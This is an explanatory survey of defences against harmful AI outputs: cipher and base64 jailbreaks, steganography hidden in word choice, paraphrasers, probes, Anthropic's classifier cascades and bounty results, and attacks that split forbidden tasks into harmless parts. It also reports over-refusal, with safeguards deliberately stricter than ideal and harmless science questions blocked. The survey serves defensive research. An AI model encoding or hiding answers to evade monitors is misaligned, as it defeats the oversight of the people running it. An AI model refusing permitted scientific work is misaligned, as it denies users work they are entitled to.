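Refusing to write text the filter cannot read is only a partial solution, because the model has to recognise when a user is asking for an encoding. Translating a letter into Welsh or replacing the names in a case report with initials also changes text in a way the user can often reverse. No sharp line separates these requests from requests for a cipher, so the model will sometimes misjudge them.

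The rule also has to cover tools, because a model that can run code could encode an answer that way. So the filter has to check what the code prints too. Users can still encode an answer after they receive it, but by then the filter has already read it.

### Enforcing the rule

The easiest way to stop a model from writing text the filter cannot read is to train it to refuse. But many providers sell fine-tuning services, which let customers train a model further on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) is about customers who use such a service to teach a model a cipher, so that it answers harmful requests in a form that ordinary checks miss.

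The researchers tested several monitors on seven ciphers. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which is not designed to detect ciphers, caught at most 0.2% of the harmful requests in any cipher. A Claude model told to reject encoded messages caught every request in the five ciphers whose text looked encoded, but only 46% and 81% in the two that hid the request in ordinary-looking text.

A probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it guards, caught 97% to 100%, even with ciphers not in its training data. This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't test the probe against anyone trying to fool it.

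Simpler software can also flag visible ciphers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe filters that look for suspicious patterns, such as long runs of numbers, or for high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a reference model. They consider both filters a first defence that needs little computation but that a capable adversary can evade. A perplexity filter may also flag harmless text, such as a serial number or a poem in a rare language, if similar text was rare in the reference model's training data.

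A service can also restrict the characters the model may use, which constrained decoding can enforce exactly. An English-language service loses little by removing invisible characters and foreign letters that look like English ones. But the restriction doesn't prevent encodings that use ordinary characters.

The most common of these encodings is base64, which lets software send any data as text. It takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time, splits them into four groups of six bits, and writes each group as one of 64 characters. For example, "Hi!" becomes "SGkh". Base64 uses no key, so a program can reverse it exactly and pass the plain text to the filter.

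Decoding text before filtering it can make a large difference to small filters. Ball and colleagues tested Llama Guard 2, a filter with 8 billion parameters, on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It let through 34% of them in plain text and between 66% and 88% in five simple encodings. The test used prompts, but an output filter that can't decode a format has the same problem. Since someone can encode a text several times, the provider should also limit the number of layers it decodes and refuse anything that is still unreadable.

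### What disguise costs the person using it

A disguised answer that gets past the filter may be a worse answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. The model answered 74.2% correctly in normal exchanges, but only 32.3% and 49% under two forms of disguise. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first disguise removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

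Losses like these once seemed a safeguard in themselves. Anthropic argued in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that jailbreaks that substantially reduce a model's capabilities are unlikely to help an attacker. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reported that jailbreaks made models up to 91% less useful, and that more capable models did not lose less of their usefulness.

Newer measurements contradict that last finding. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%.

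Stronger models lose less partly because they are better at reading ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not, and in a sample of answers from three models, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79). Weaker models mostly failed at decoding, before they could reason about the question.

Some of the loss remains. On average across all the models, jailbreaks lowered scores by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and by 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complicated jailbreak may use up capacity the model needs for reasoning, though they didn't test this. In a preliminary experiment with a longer agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%.

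The averages also include jailbreaks without ciphers, many of which reduced the stronger models' performance very little. Complex ciphers that often evaded Anthropic's classifier still reduced a model's performance by roughly a third. The jailbreak that evaded the classifier most reliably lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%, but it did not depend on a cipher, so the readable-text rule would probably not have stopped it.

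Zhu and colleagues expect writing in cipher to degrade future models' answers even less, and advise developers not to rely on this degradation when they argue that a model is safe. This makes the readable-text rule more valuable, because a strong model can give useful answers in many ciphers unless something stops it. The rule would add little protection if writing in cipher ruined every answer.

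### Messages hidden in ordinary prose

The rule does not prevent steganography, which is hiding a message in text that reads normally. The filter can read every sentence of such a text, so it passes.

A writer can hide a message in its choice of words only when several wordings are suitable. If a model would normally write "big" or "large" with equal probability, its choice can carry one bit. If it would write "big" 99% of the time, the choice can carry only about 0.08 bits on average, unless the model uses "large" suspiciously often.

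The general limit is the entropy of the output,

H = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x),

where the sum covers every text x the model might write, and p(x) is the probability of that text. Rinberg and colleagues use the result that no scheme can send more hidden information than this, and note that some schemes come close to it. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), older methods hid little because they altered an existing text, which has few places where a change would go unnoticed. Generating new text with a language model leaves far more room.

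If a model's choices have an average entropy of one bit per token, a 500-token answer can hide up to 500 bits. A 3,000-character recipe, compressed to two bits per character, takes 6,000 bits and would fit into twelve such answers.

In the most secure schemes for hiding messages in text, every text is exactly as probable as it would be without a hidden message, so no test of the text alone can detect one. The provider can still try to destroy the message by rewriting the text, or reduce the number of choices that could carry it.

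### Rewriting the output

A paraphraser is a second model that rewrites the answer in different words, which should destroy a message hidden in the choice of words. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, built several schemes that hid random bits in the answers of GPT-4 and other models, and had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the answers. Under the right conditions, even their best schemes could convey no more than about 3 bits per kilobyte after paraphrasing. At that rate, the 6,000-bit recipe would need about two megabytes of prose, or roughly 340,000 words.

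Paraphrasing can make an answer worse. The paraphraser also has to be trustworthy and unable to read the hidden message, because otherwise it might preserve the message. Roger and Greenblatt therefore paraphrased with a weaker model than GPT-4.

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that a compromised model's hidden messages largely survived changes to the start of a text, and concludes that only significant paraphrasing would be a defence. In the same experiments, further fine-tuning on harmless data was very effective. The share of hidden bits that a recipient could recover correctly fell from 96% to 65% after about 1,500 examples, and to 50%, no better than guessing, after 7,000.

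In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) compared two paraphrasers on a toy task in which a model tracked coin flips using code words. An ordinary paraphraser left most of the hidden content inaccessible to a monitor. A paraphraser they had trained to expose hidden content made nearly all of it accessible, without making the text less useful to the model that wrote it.

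Some schemes are designed to survive paraphrasing, and a faithful paraphrase must preserve any information carried by the facts themselves. Ball and colleagues prove a related limit on filters that edit prompts. If a watermark (a hidden statistical mark) can survive a certain class of edits, harmful instructions can survive any efficient filter restricted to those edits.

Paraphrasing is also unsuitable for text whose exact wording matters, such as computer code, contracts, quotations and poems. A provider could exempt these, but they could then still carry hidden messages.

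### Taking away the random choices

A number called a seed determines a language model's random choices of tokens, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should write the same text. Rinberg and colleagues use this to stop an attacker who controls a provider's server from smuggling out the model's weights inside its answers. A separate, trusted computer regenerates some of the answers with the recorded seeds and flags tokens that don't match.

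The match is imperfect because small rounding differences leave about 2% of tokens undetermined. If each of these tokens allows two choices, and the recipient doesn't know the seed, the attacker can hide little more than 0.02 bits per token. That is about 10 bits in a 500-token answer, compared with 500 bits in the earlier example.

In tests on the model Qwen3-30B, the check reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the original amount. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

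This method can't stop a model that has learned to hide messages, because the trusted copy would write the same text, message included, and the text would pass the check. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) also shows that the seed can carry a message if the sender can choose it, so the provider has to control the seed.

### Looking for the effect of a hidden message

A provider that can't detect a hidden message in a text may still be able to detect its effect. Anwar and colleagues measure the steganographic gap, which is the difference between how much a text helps a model that may know the code and how much it helps a similar model that doesn't. In the coin task, one model's notes raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points but that of a model without the code words by only about 4, so the notes contained something that only their writer could use.

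This works well for a model's private reasoning, because the provider can run both models on the same notes. It doesn't work when the recipient is a person elsewhere, whose actions the provider can't observe.

Anwar and colleagues report that Anthropic was the only leading developer to have published tests for such encoded reasoning. Anthropic trains one copy of a base model on another model's reasoning and a second copy on a paraphrase of it. If the first copy performs better, the original wording may have contained hidden information, or the paraphraser may have dropped useful steps. If both perform equally well, any hidden information may have survived the paraphrase, or the first copy may have failed to learn the code.

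### Legitimate uses of unreadable text

People have many harmless reasons to ask for text that looks like a cipher. Web developers embed small images in base64, and programmers use hashes, short strings computed from a file's contents, to check that a download is intact. Others want compressed data, a coded message for a treasure hunt, or a chemical formula in specialist notation.

A provider can restore many of these uses by encoding the text after the filter has checked it. The model writes the treasure-hunt clue in plain English, the filter reads it, and ordinary software then applies the cipher. This also works for base64, compression and hashes. The results can also be more accurate, because software makes no copying errors. *base64bench*, a 2025 test of how well models handle base64 without tools, was prompted by an error of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro had encoded a record almost correctly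 but got many characters of a cryptographic key wrong, which would have made the key useless.

Random passwords and keys have no plain version to check, but a random number generator can supply them so that the model doesn't control the characters. If a user wants a string moved from one file to another, software can confirm that the copy is exact. The filter can read code that performs encryption, so the rule doesn't have to ban it. The provider only has to keep the model from using that code to encode its own answers before the filter reads them.

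Rare languages are harder to handle because a large model may write a language that a small filter can't read. A strict rule would then deny the service to everyone who wants to use that language. The provider could have a stronger model translate each answer for the filter, but this would take more computation and introduce some mistranslations. Similarly, each specialist notation needs its own decoder or trained classifier.

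Measurements of over-blocking are scarce. The *Constitutional Classifiers++* system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in Anthropic's real traffic. Harmless encoded text that was flagged can't exceed that share, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report it separately. Their system also targets a narrow range of weapons-related content, so a rule against all unreadable text would probably block more.

In the study of fine-tuning services, the Claude monitor that rejected encoded messages was right in at least 99.6% of cases on two sets of protein questions, a subject full of long strings of letters. On one set of general questions it was right in only 83.0%. These figures count both harmless requests that it blocked and harmful ones that it missed, so they are only a rough guide to the rate of over-blocking. *base64bench* reports that models or their classifiers "semi-regularly" refused harmless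 test strings that resembled real keys, but gives no count.

None of these sources measures how often users ask for encoded text, or how often a filter blocks harmless answers in rare languages. A provider could estimate both by running the rule on real traffic without enforcing it, and having people who know the format or language review a sample of what it would have blocked.

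## How much does a classifier catch when it reads the whole exchange as it is written?

A readable answer can still be impossible to judge on its own. For example, advice to keep taking the tablets is dangerous if the patient is having an allergic reaction. An exchange classifier can catch such cases because it judges the response together with the prompt.

The prompt may explain how to decode the answer, and the encoding theorem of Glukhov and colleagues does not cover a filter that reads both the prompt and the answer. Such a filter still can't decide what every program does, or stop someone from combining harmless answers from separate conversations.

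Context doesn't help with the output theorem of Ball and colleagues either, because the filter in that theorem already receives the prompt. An exchange classifier therefore comes with no guarantee, and how much it catches has to be measured. Anthropic has published measurements for a series of these classifiers.

An exchange classifier therefore comes with no guarantee, and the only way to learn how much it catches is to measure it. Anthropic has published measurements for a series of such systems.

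### Separate classifiers for prompts and outputs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which had one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language that lists forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers on both kinds of subject. Software then translates, rephrases and disguises them to add variety, and the researchers train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new subject, they change the rules and generate new examples.

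The output classifier is a streaming classifier, meaning that it scores a response while the model is generating it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the response.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a subject. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (uncertainty range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

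In a sample of the recorded attacks, 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. A later version, with rules about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It also blocked over 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the paid testers had not attacked this version, so the evidence of resistance to determined people came from the unusable prototype.

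### One classifier, then a cascade

Further tests showed that separate classifiers for the prompt and the response could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced them with one exchange classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained for the task. It first reads the prompt alone, then checks the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The new design needed 50% more computation because the earlier output classifier was a smaller model.

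To reduce this, the researchers built a cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The small classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

The small classifier used about a third as much computation per run as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. For every 100 exchanges, the small classifier therefore used as much computation as about 33 runs of the large one, and the large one ran about 10 times, for a total equivalent to about 43 runs instead of 100. With newer models and more efficient software, the cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier.

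The small classifier still accounted for 77% of the remaining computation because it read everything. The January 2026 version replaces it with a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activations. This adds almost no computation, since the model produces them anyway. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For these exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

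In tests on recorded attacks, a probe and a classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone. They also missed fewer attacks than a pair of classifiers did, apparently because a probe and a classifier tend to make different mistakes. But the classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates, and nothing else in the system checks the rest.

### How the probe learns when to raise the alarm

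A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum, called a logit, is above zero when the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful is above one half. Training is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score after every token.

Cunningham and colleagues make two changes to the usual training method. The first is to average the logits over the latest 16 tokens. Suppose one harmless word gets a logit of +20 after 15 tokens with logits of −4. On its own, a logit of +20 would indicate near certainty of harm. The average is −2.5, or a probability of about 8%, so the word doesn't trigger a false alarm. In live use, the software keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

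The second change concerns harmless openings. Imagine two exchanges that start with the same paragraph about laboratory equipment, only one of which goes on to give forbidden instructions. Ordinary training would label the paragraph harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, which would push the probe towards 50% for a paragraph that is in fact harmless. To avoid this, the researchers multiply the error at each token t by a weight

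w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s),

where z_t is the averaged logit at that token and the sum covers every scored token s in the exchange. (The general formula also divides each logit by a constant, which they set to 1.)

With these weights, a token whose averaged logit is −5 gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of one at +3. In a harmful exchange, the probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, provided it flags the exchange later. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so the penalty is heavy. This suits a streaming system, where one alarm ends the response.

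Both changes reduced the share of attacks that the probe missed, and combining them reduced it the most. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data, a probe that read every layer of the model missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5.

### What the paid attackers found

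To compare the systems, Anthropic gave testers eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues count a vulnerability as serious when a single method gets the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Test queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Computation relative to first system | Real traffic refused |
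|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Reading the whole exchange probably made attacks harder. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. If all four systems were equally hard to defeat, the newer ones would show an advantage this large by chance less than 5% of the time. But this calculation treats each query as an independent attempt, and testers usually build on earlier attempts.

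The counts don't establish that adding the probe was a further improvement. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none nearly half the time. The saving in computation is much clearer, since the system with the probe needs about an eighth as much computation as the cascade without it.

The tests also changed. From the two-stage cascade onwards, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and showed testers the old ones with their grading criteria. It also raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid less for methods that answered only some of the questions. The guarded model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5.

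Four of the methods that defeated the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers found one such method against the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours. In the bounty programme, nobody found one for either cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the version with the probe may likewise depend on who was trying, and 1,736 hours of testing is little compared with the time attackers have once a model is public.

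### Two refusal rates for the older design

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the older design, but their own table lists the older design at 0.073%. The two figures for the older design come from different systems and measurements.

The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model when the 2025 classifiers, with the chemical-weapons rules, ran on the sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.073% is the refusal rate of a rebuilt version of the two-classifier design during its first week on live traffic. Its rules covered all four types of weapon, and the researchers had set its thresholds so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

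The rebuilt version is the better comparison because the table gives both its refusals and its vulnerabilities. Compared with that version, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, rather than by seven-eighths. The two intermediate systems refused even less. The 0.050% is the rate at which the new system would have refused, measured over a month in which it ran on real traffic without blocking anything.

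All these figures include refusals of harmful requests, so they aren't error rates. The new system would refuse about 500 out of a million exchanges, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of those were harmless.

### Tests by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, but that finding them took much more effort than before for some kinds of request. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. In February 2026, UK AISI announced what it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. In more than 3,700 hours of earlier human testing, only one attack had fully succeeded.

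Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested newer models for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They combined publicly known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an expert, and used them with requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subjects.

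| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

The zeros show that a provider can block a wide range of known attacks, including many that work on a competitor's model. They apply to each service as a whole, so they don't show how much of the protection comes from classifiers and how much from the model's own training.

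These results are also weak evidence about more determined attackers. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, although they consider these particularly effective against the best-protected systems. The techniques they did include can form more than 100 million combinations. If one combination in 1,000 worked, a random sample of 1,000 would include no working combination more than a third of the time.

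The scoring may also have missed some successes. In a check against human labels, the automatic graders missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks, so a method that worked on 90% of requests could score below the 75% threshold.

### Text that the user has already seen

A streaming classifier can stop a response but can't take back the part the user has already read. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) measured how much text reaches users before a response is stopped. In March 2025 they asked Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen 80 politically sensitive questions, each in three written forms of language. They repeated each question five times and recorded what the services sent to the user's computer.

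All five services had already sent some or all of an answer by the time an output filter blocked it. The blocked answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as their complete answers. Sometimes the text appeared briefly on screen before an error message replaced it. Baidu-Chat sent the full answer but displayed only part of it.

Output blocking was also inconsistent. Across the five services, there were 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but the service blocked its answer in all five runs in only 29 of those cases. Blocks on the question itself were very consistent. A language model usually words its answer differently each time, so an output filter may judge different text in each run. These filters enforce political censorship, so we can infer little about classifiers for weapons from their error rates. The timing problem, however,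 affects any service that sends text before checking it.

Anthropic had a similar problem during its first red-teaming programme. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged the response.

Common scoring methods hide this kind of failure. In their tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier raised an alarm at any point, which they acknowledge may understate how often attacks succeed. *ADTGuard* (2026), which introduces another streaming classifier, points out that the usual streaming score also gives full credit for an alarm on the last token, by which time the user may have the whole answer.

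Other developers have chosen different compromises between speed and caution:

- *Every token.* *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate guard model with one component for the prompt and another that labels each new token of the response safe, unsafe or controversial. The provider decides what to do about each label. *ADTGuard* also withholds the token that triggers the alarm, but the user keeps the earlier ones.
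- *Every sentence.* With *SentGuard* (2026), the user sees only sentences that the guard has already checked. The model writes the next sentence in the meantime, which keeps the delay short.
- *The whole response.* The guard has the most context and nothing leaks, but the user has to wait for the complete answer.

If a model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back a 25-token sentence adds about half a second plus the time for the check. Holding back a 1,000-token answer adds 20 seconds, which may be acceptable for a written report but is annoying in a conversation. A provider could hold back the whole answer only when the prompt looks suspicious.

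Sentence-by-sentence checking doesn't completely solve the problem. Five sentences may each look harmless in context until the sixth reveals their purpose, and by then the user has already read them.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents a guard meant to flag harmful responses earlier by forecasting, from the response so far, how likely the rest is to be harmful. Flagging earlier lets less harmful text through, but it also stops some responses that would have turned out to be harmless. The probe of Cunningham and colleagues has the opposite bias, because it is trained not to flag a harmless opening.

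### Does filtering need as much computation as the model?

Ball and colleagues conclude from their theorems that safety must receive at least as many resources as capability, and that a filter needs access to the model's internals. Anthropic's results count against the first conclusion as practical advice but fit the second.

The final system uses 3.5% as much computation as the older classifiers. If those added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two measurements come from different systems.

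A probe needs little computation because it reuses work the model has already done. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. *PGuard* (2026) uses the same idea for models that handle both text and images. The calculation that predicts the next token also supplies the score for the current one. A provider can reduce the computation further by scoring only every few tokens, but alarms then come later.

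This is consistent with the theorems, which show that some models and some harmful content would defeat any external filter that is too weak. In the proofs, the malicious model unlocks or hides the forbidden content, so the content passes through its internal state. A probe might in principle find it there, so the theorems don't cover filters that read the internal state. But no theorem guarantees that a probe will succeed, and a probe would be of little use if the model's internal state contained no sign that, say, a business plan would do damage years later.

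Ball and colleagues offer some experimental support for their view. They tested two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts, then had the same filters check the responses to the prompts that got through. Llama Guard 2 passed between 59% and 67% of these responses, and ShieldGemma, with 2 billion parameters, passed between 83% and 90%. These figures count every response that passed, regardless of how harmful it was. They show that two small general-purpose filters were weak, but Anthropic's specialised system had a much better record with very little added computation.

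More computation helps a separate classifier. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that the larger ones were consistently more robust. A cascade can concentrate this computation on the small share of exchanges that need it. Building a filter also takes much effort beyond the computation needed to run it, including preparing the training data and thousands of hours of human testing.

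A probe works on the activations of a particular model, so developers have to train a new one when the model changes. It also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through a provider's interface usually can't add its own probe, and a regulator can't check one properly from outside. Ball and colleagues argue that government auditors should have access to a model's weights, and the success of probes strengthens that argument.

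### Legitimate questions and uncovered subjects

These classifiers target weapons, so their mistakes fall mostly on people with scientific questions. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more for chemistry than for ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did.

A low overall refusal rate can hide a much higher rate on some subjects. Suppose one exchange in 100 is about chemistry or biology, and the system refuses only exchanges on those subjects. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% then means it refuses 5% of them. Chemists would run into refusals regularly, even though most users never would.

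Experience with Claude Fable 5 suggests that this burden can be large. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it said it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than ideal and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. When a biology question triggered the safeguards, the system switched to a less capable model, which inconveniences the user less than a refusal.

In August, Anthropic announced an update that had reduced these switches by about 85% in its tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The affected questions included how to interpret laboratory results and understand symptoms. Most of the earlier switches had therefore been on questions that Anthropic later decided the stronger model could answer. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, the next version, its classifiers still block some harmless uses, and Anthropic chose a wider safety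 margin because the model is better at cyberattacks.

Narrow rules limit false alarms, but a classifier trained only on weapons isn't designed to stop fraudulent letters or malware. A provider can write rules and generate training data for more subjects, but each one adds false alarms and needs its own testing. Subjects such as fraud are also harder to separate from legitimate work than nerve agents are, because a fraudulent invoice may look exactly like a real one.

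The classifier also reads only the current conversation, so it can connect an answer to the question that prompted it, but not to what the same user asked in another conversation or from another account.

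## Can permitted answers add up to a forbidden one?

Suppose a company's assistant is allowed to tell any employee which meeting rooms are booked, which visitors are in the building and which law firms have recently sent invoices. Each answer is harmless on its own, but an employee who collects all three might work out that the company is about to be sold. Combining permitted answers in this way is called composition, and a filter can classify every output correctly without preventing it.

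Glukhov and colleagues point out that a filter cannot determine what an answer is for if the related answers were given in other conversations, to other accounts or by other companies' models. They note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his laws of robotics, in which several robots each do a seemingly innocent part of a poisoning.

### How much can short answers carry?

Permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one even when they come from a closed list. Glukhov and colleagues show that, in the worst case, any filter that allows at least two outputs lets some information through, and that a user can accumulate any amount of it through repeated use. Only a system that always gives the same output avoids this.

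An output chosen from a list of k carries at most log2(k) bits, so n outputs carry at most n × log2(k) bits. The compressed recipe in the earlier example took 6,000 bits. Sending it would take at least 1,807 notices from the email assistant's list of ten, 635 responses from Erica's list of 700, or four free-text fields of 300 characters each. These minimums assume that the outputs can be chosen freely to carry the message. Erica chooses the response that fits a banking question, so in normal use its responses carry almost nothing about other subjects.

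A provider can use the same formula to set a volume limit. If an account may receive 100 outputs a day from a list of 1,024, it can receive at most 1,000 bits a day, so the recipe would take at least six days. Volume limits are much weaker for free text, because a harmful task may need only a few ordinary answers. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful tasks for agents, which split into six parts on average. Blocking a six-part task by volume alone would require a limit of five answers, which would make almost any service useless.

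Checking combinations in advance soon becomes impossible too. If each check takes five minutes, checking every ordered pair from a list of 1,024 messages would take ten years without a break, and checking every sequence of five would take nearly 11 billion years.

Glukhov and colleagues qualify their result in several ways. The user must know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. A model that can output any letter of the alphabet doesn't reveal a secret text, because the user would already have to know the text to put the letters in the right order. Rules on inputs can also block the requests that the worst case depends on. And if the outputs go to a tool, such as one that sends email, the tool may be unable to combine them into anything harmful.

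The first qualification offers less protection than it used to, because a language model can now split a task into pieces. Kothamasu and colleagues had GPT-4o split their tasks, and three guard models classified about 97% of the parts as harmless. In *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), experts split two harmful tasks by hand and tested nine models. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when one prompt contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when they came in separate conversations. Splitting made little difference for some models, including GPT-5.4.

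### Measuring what a set of answers gives away

A filter usually labels each output as permitted or forbidden, which leaves no way to express that ten permitted answers are riskier than one. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much a set of answers raises someone's confidence in a forbidden conclusion. They call a person who seeks such a conclusion an inferential adversary. If this person gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of p before using the model and q afterwards, the leakage is

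q × log(q / p).

With logarithms to base 2, a rise from 10% to 90% is a leakage of 2.85 bits, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is only 0.029 bits. The probability grows ninefold in both cases, but multiplying by q makes the second leakage much smaller, which reflects that the person still has almost no idea of the answer.

They tested the measure on multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A small model tried to learn the answers from a larger one, while a guard model filtered both the prompts and the responses. Harmless-looking questions leaked more than a standard jailbreak method in all four comparisons, though one of the differences could easily have been chance. In biology, one small model gained 0.95 from harmless-looking questions and 0.43 from jailbreaks, and the harmless-looking questions triggered the filter less than a third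 as often. Making a weapon takes much more than choosing the right option in a test, so these figures are better for comparing methods than for estimating danger.

The measure also allows a guarantee. Suppose a defence ensures that a single answer leaks at most ε on average, whatever the question and whatever the person already believes. Then k answers leak at most

kε + (a term for the dependence between the answers).

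If the answers are independent, given what the person already believes, the last term is zero, and 100 answers with ε = 0.005 leak at most 0.5. But the term can be large. For example, if a safe's code is the sum of two numbers that each look random, either number alone reveals nothing about the code, so ε is zero, but together they reveal all of it.

Glukhov and colleagues give one defence that meets the limit on single answers. It returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. The value of t is ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak on average, capped at 1. If the worst answer could leak 0.5 and ε is 0.005, then t is 0.01. Ordinary users would receive an empty reply 99 times out of 100 wherever the defence applied, so answers would be 1% as useful on average.

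They prove more generally that any defence with such a guarantee can give an honest user little information about a question whose answer is closely tied to a forbidden one. It would therefore withhold much more useful information from a toxicologist than from a poet. Applying the guarantee also requires knowing the most a real model could leak, which nobody has a practical way to calculate.

The approach comes from privacy research, which found that removing names from a database does not protect people, because a combination of ordinary facts often identifies one person. Differential privacy, a method from 2006, adds noise to the results to limit how much they can reveal about anyone. The noise leaves an average somewhat inaccurate but still useful to a statistician, whereas a language model that usually returns nothing would help almost nobody.

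### Monitors that keep a history

Most practical defences make no such guarantee. They store earlier requests or answers and look for pieces that belong together.

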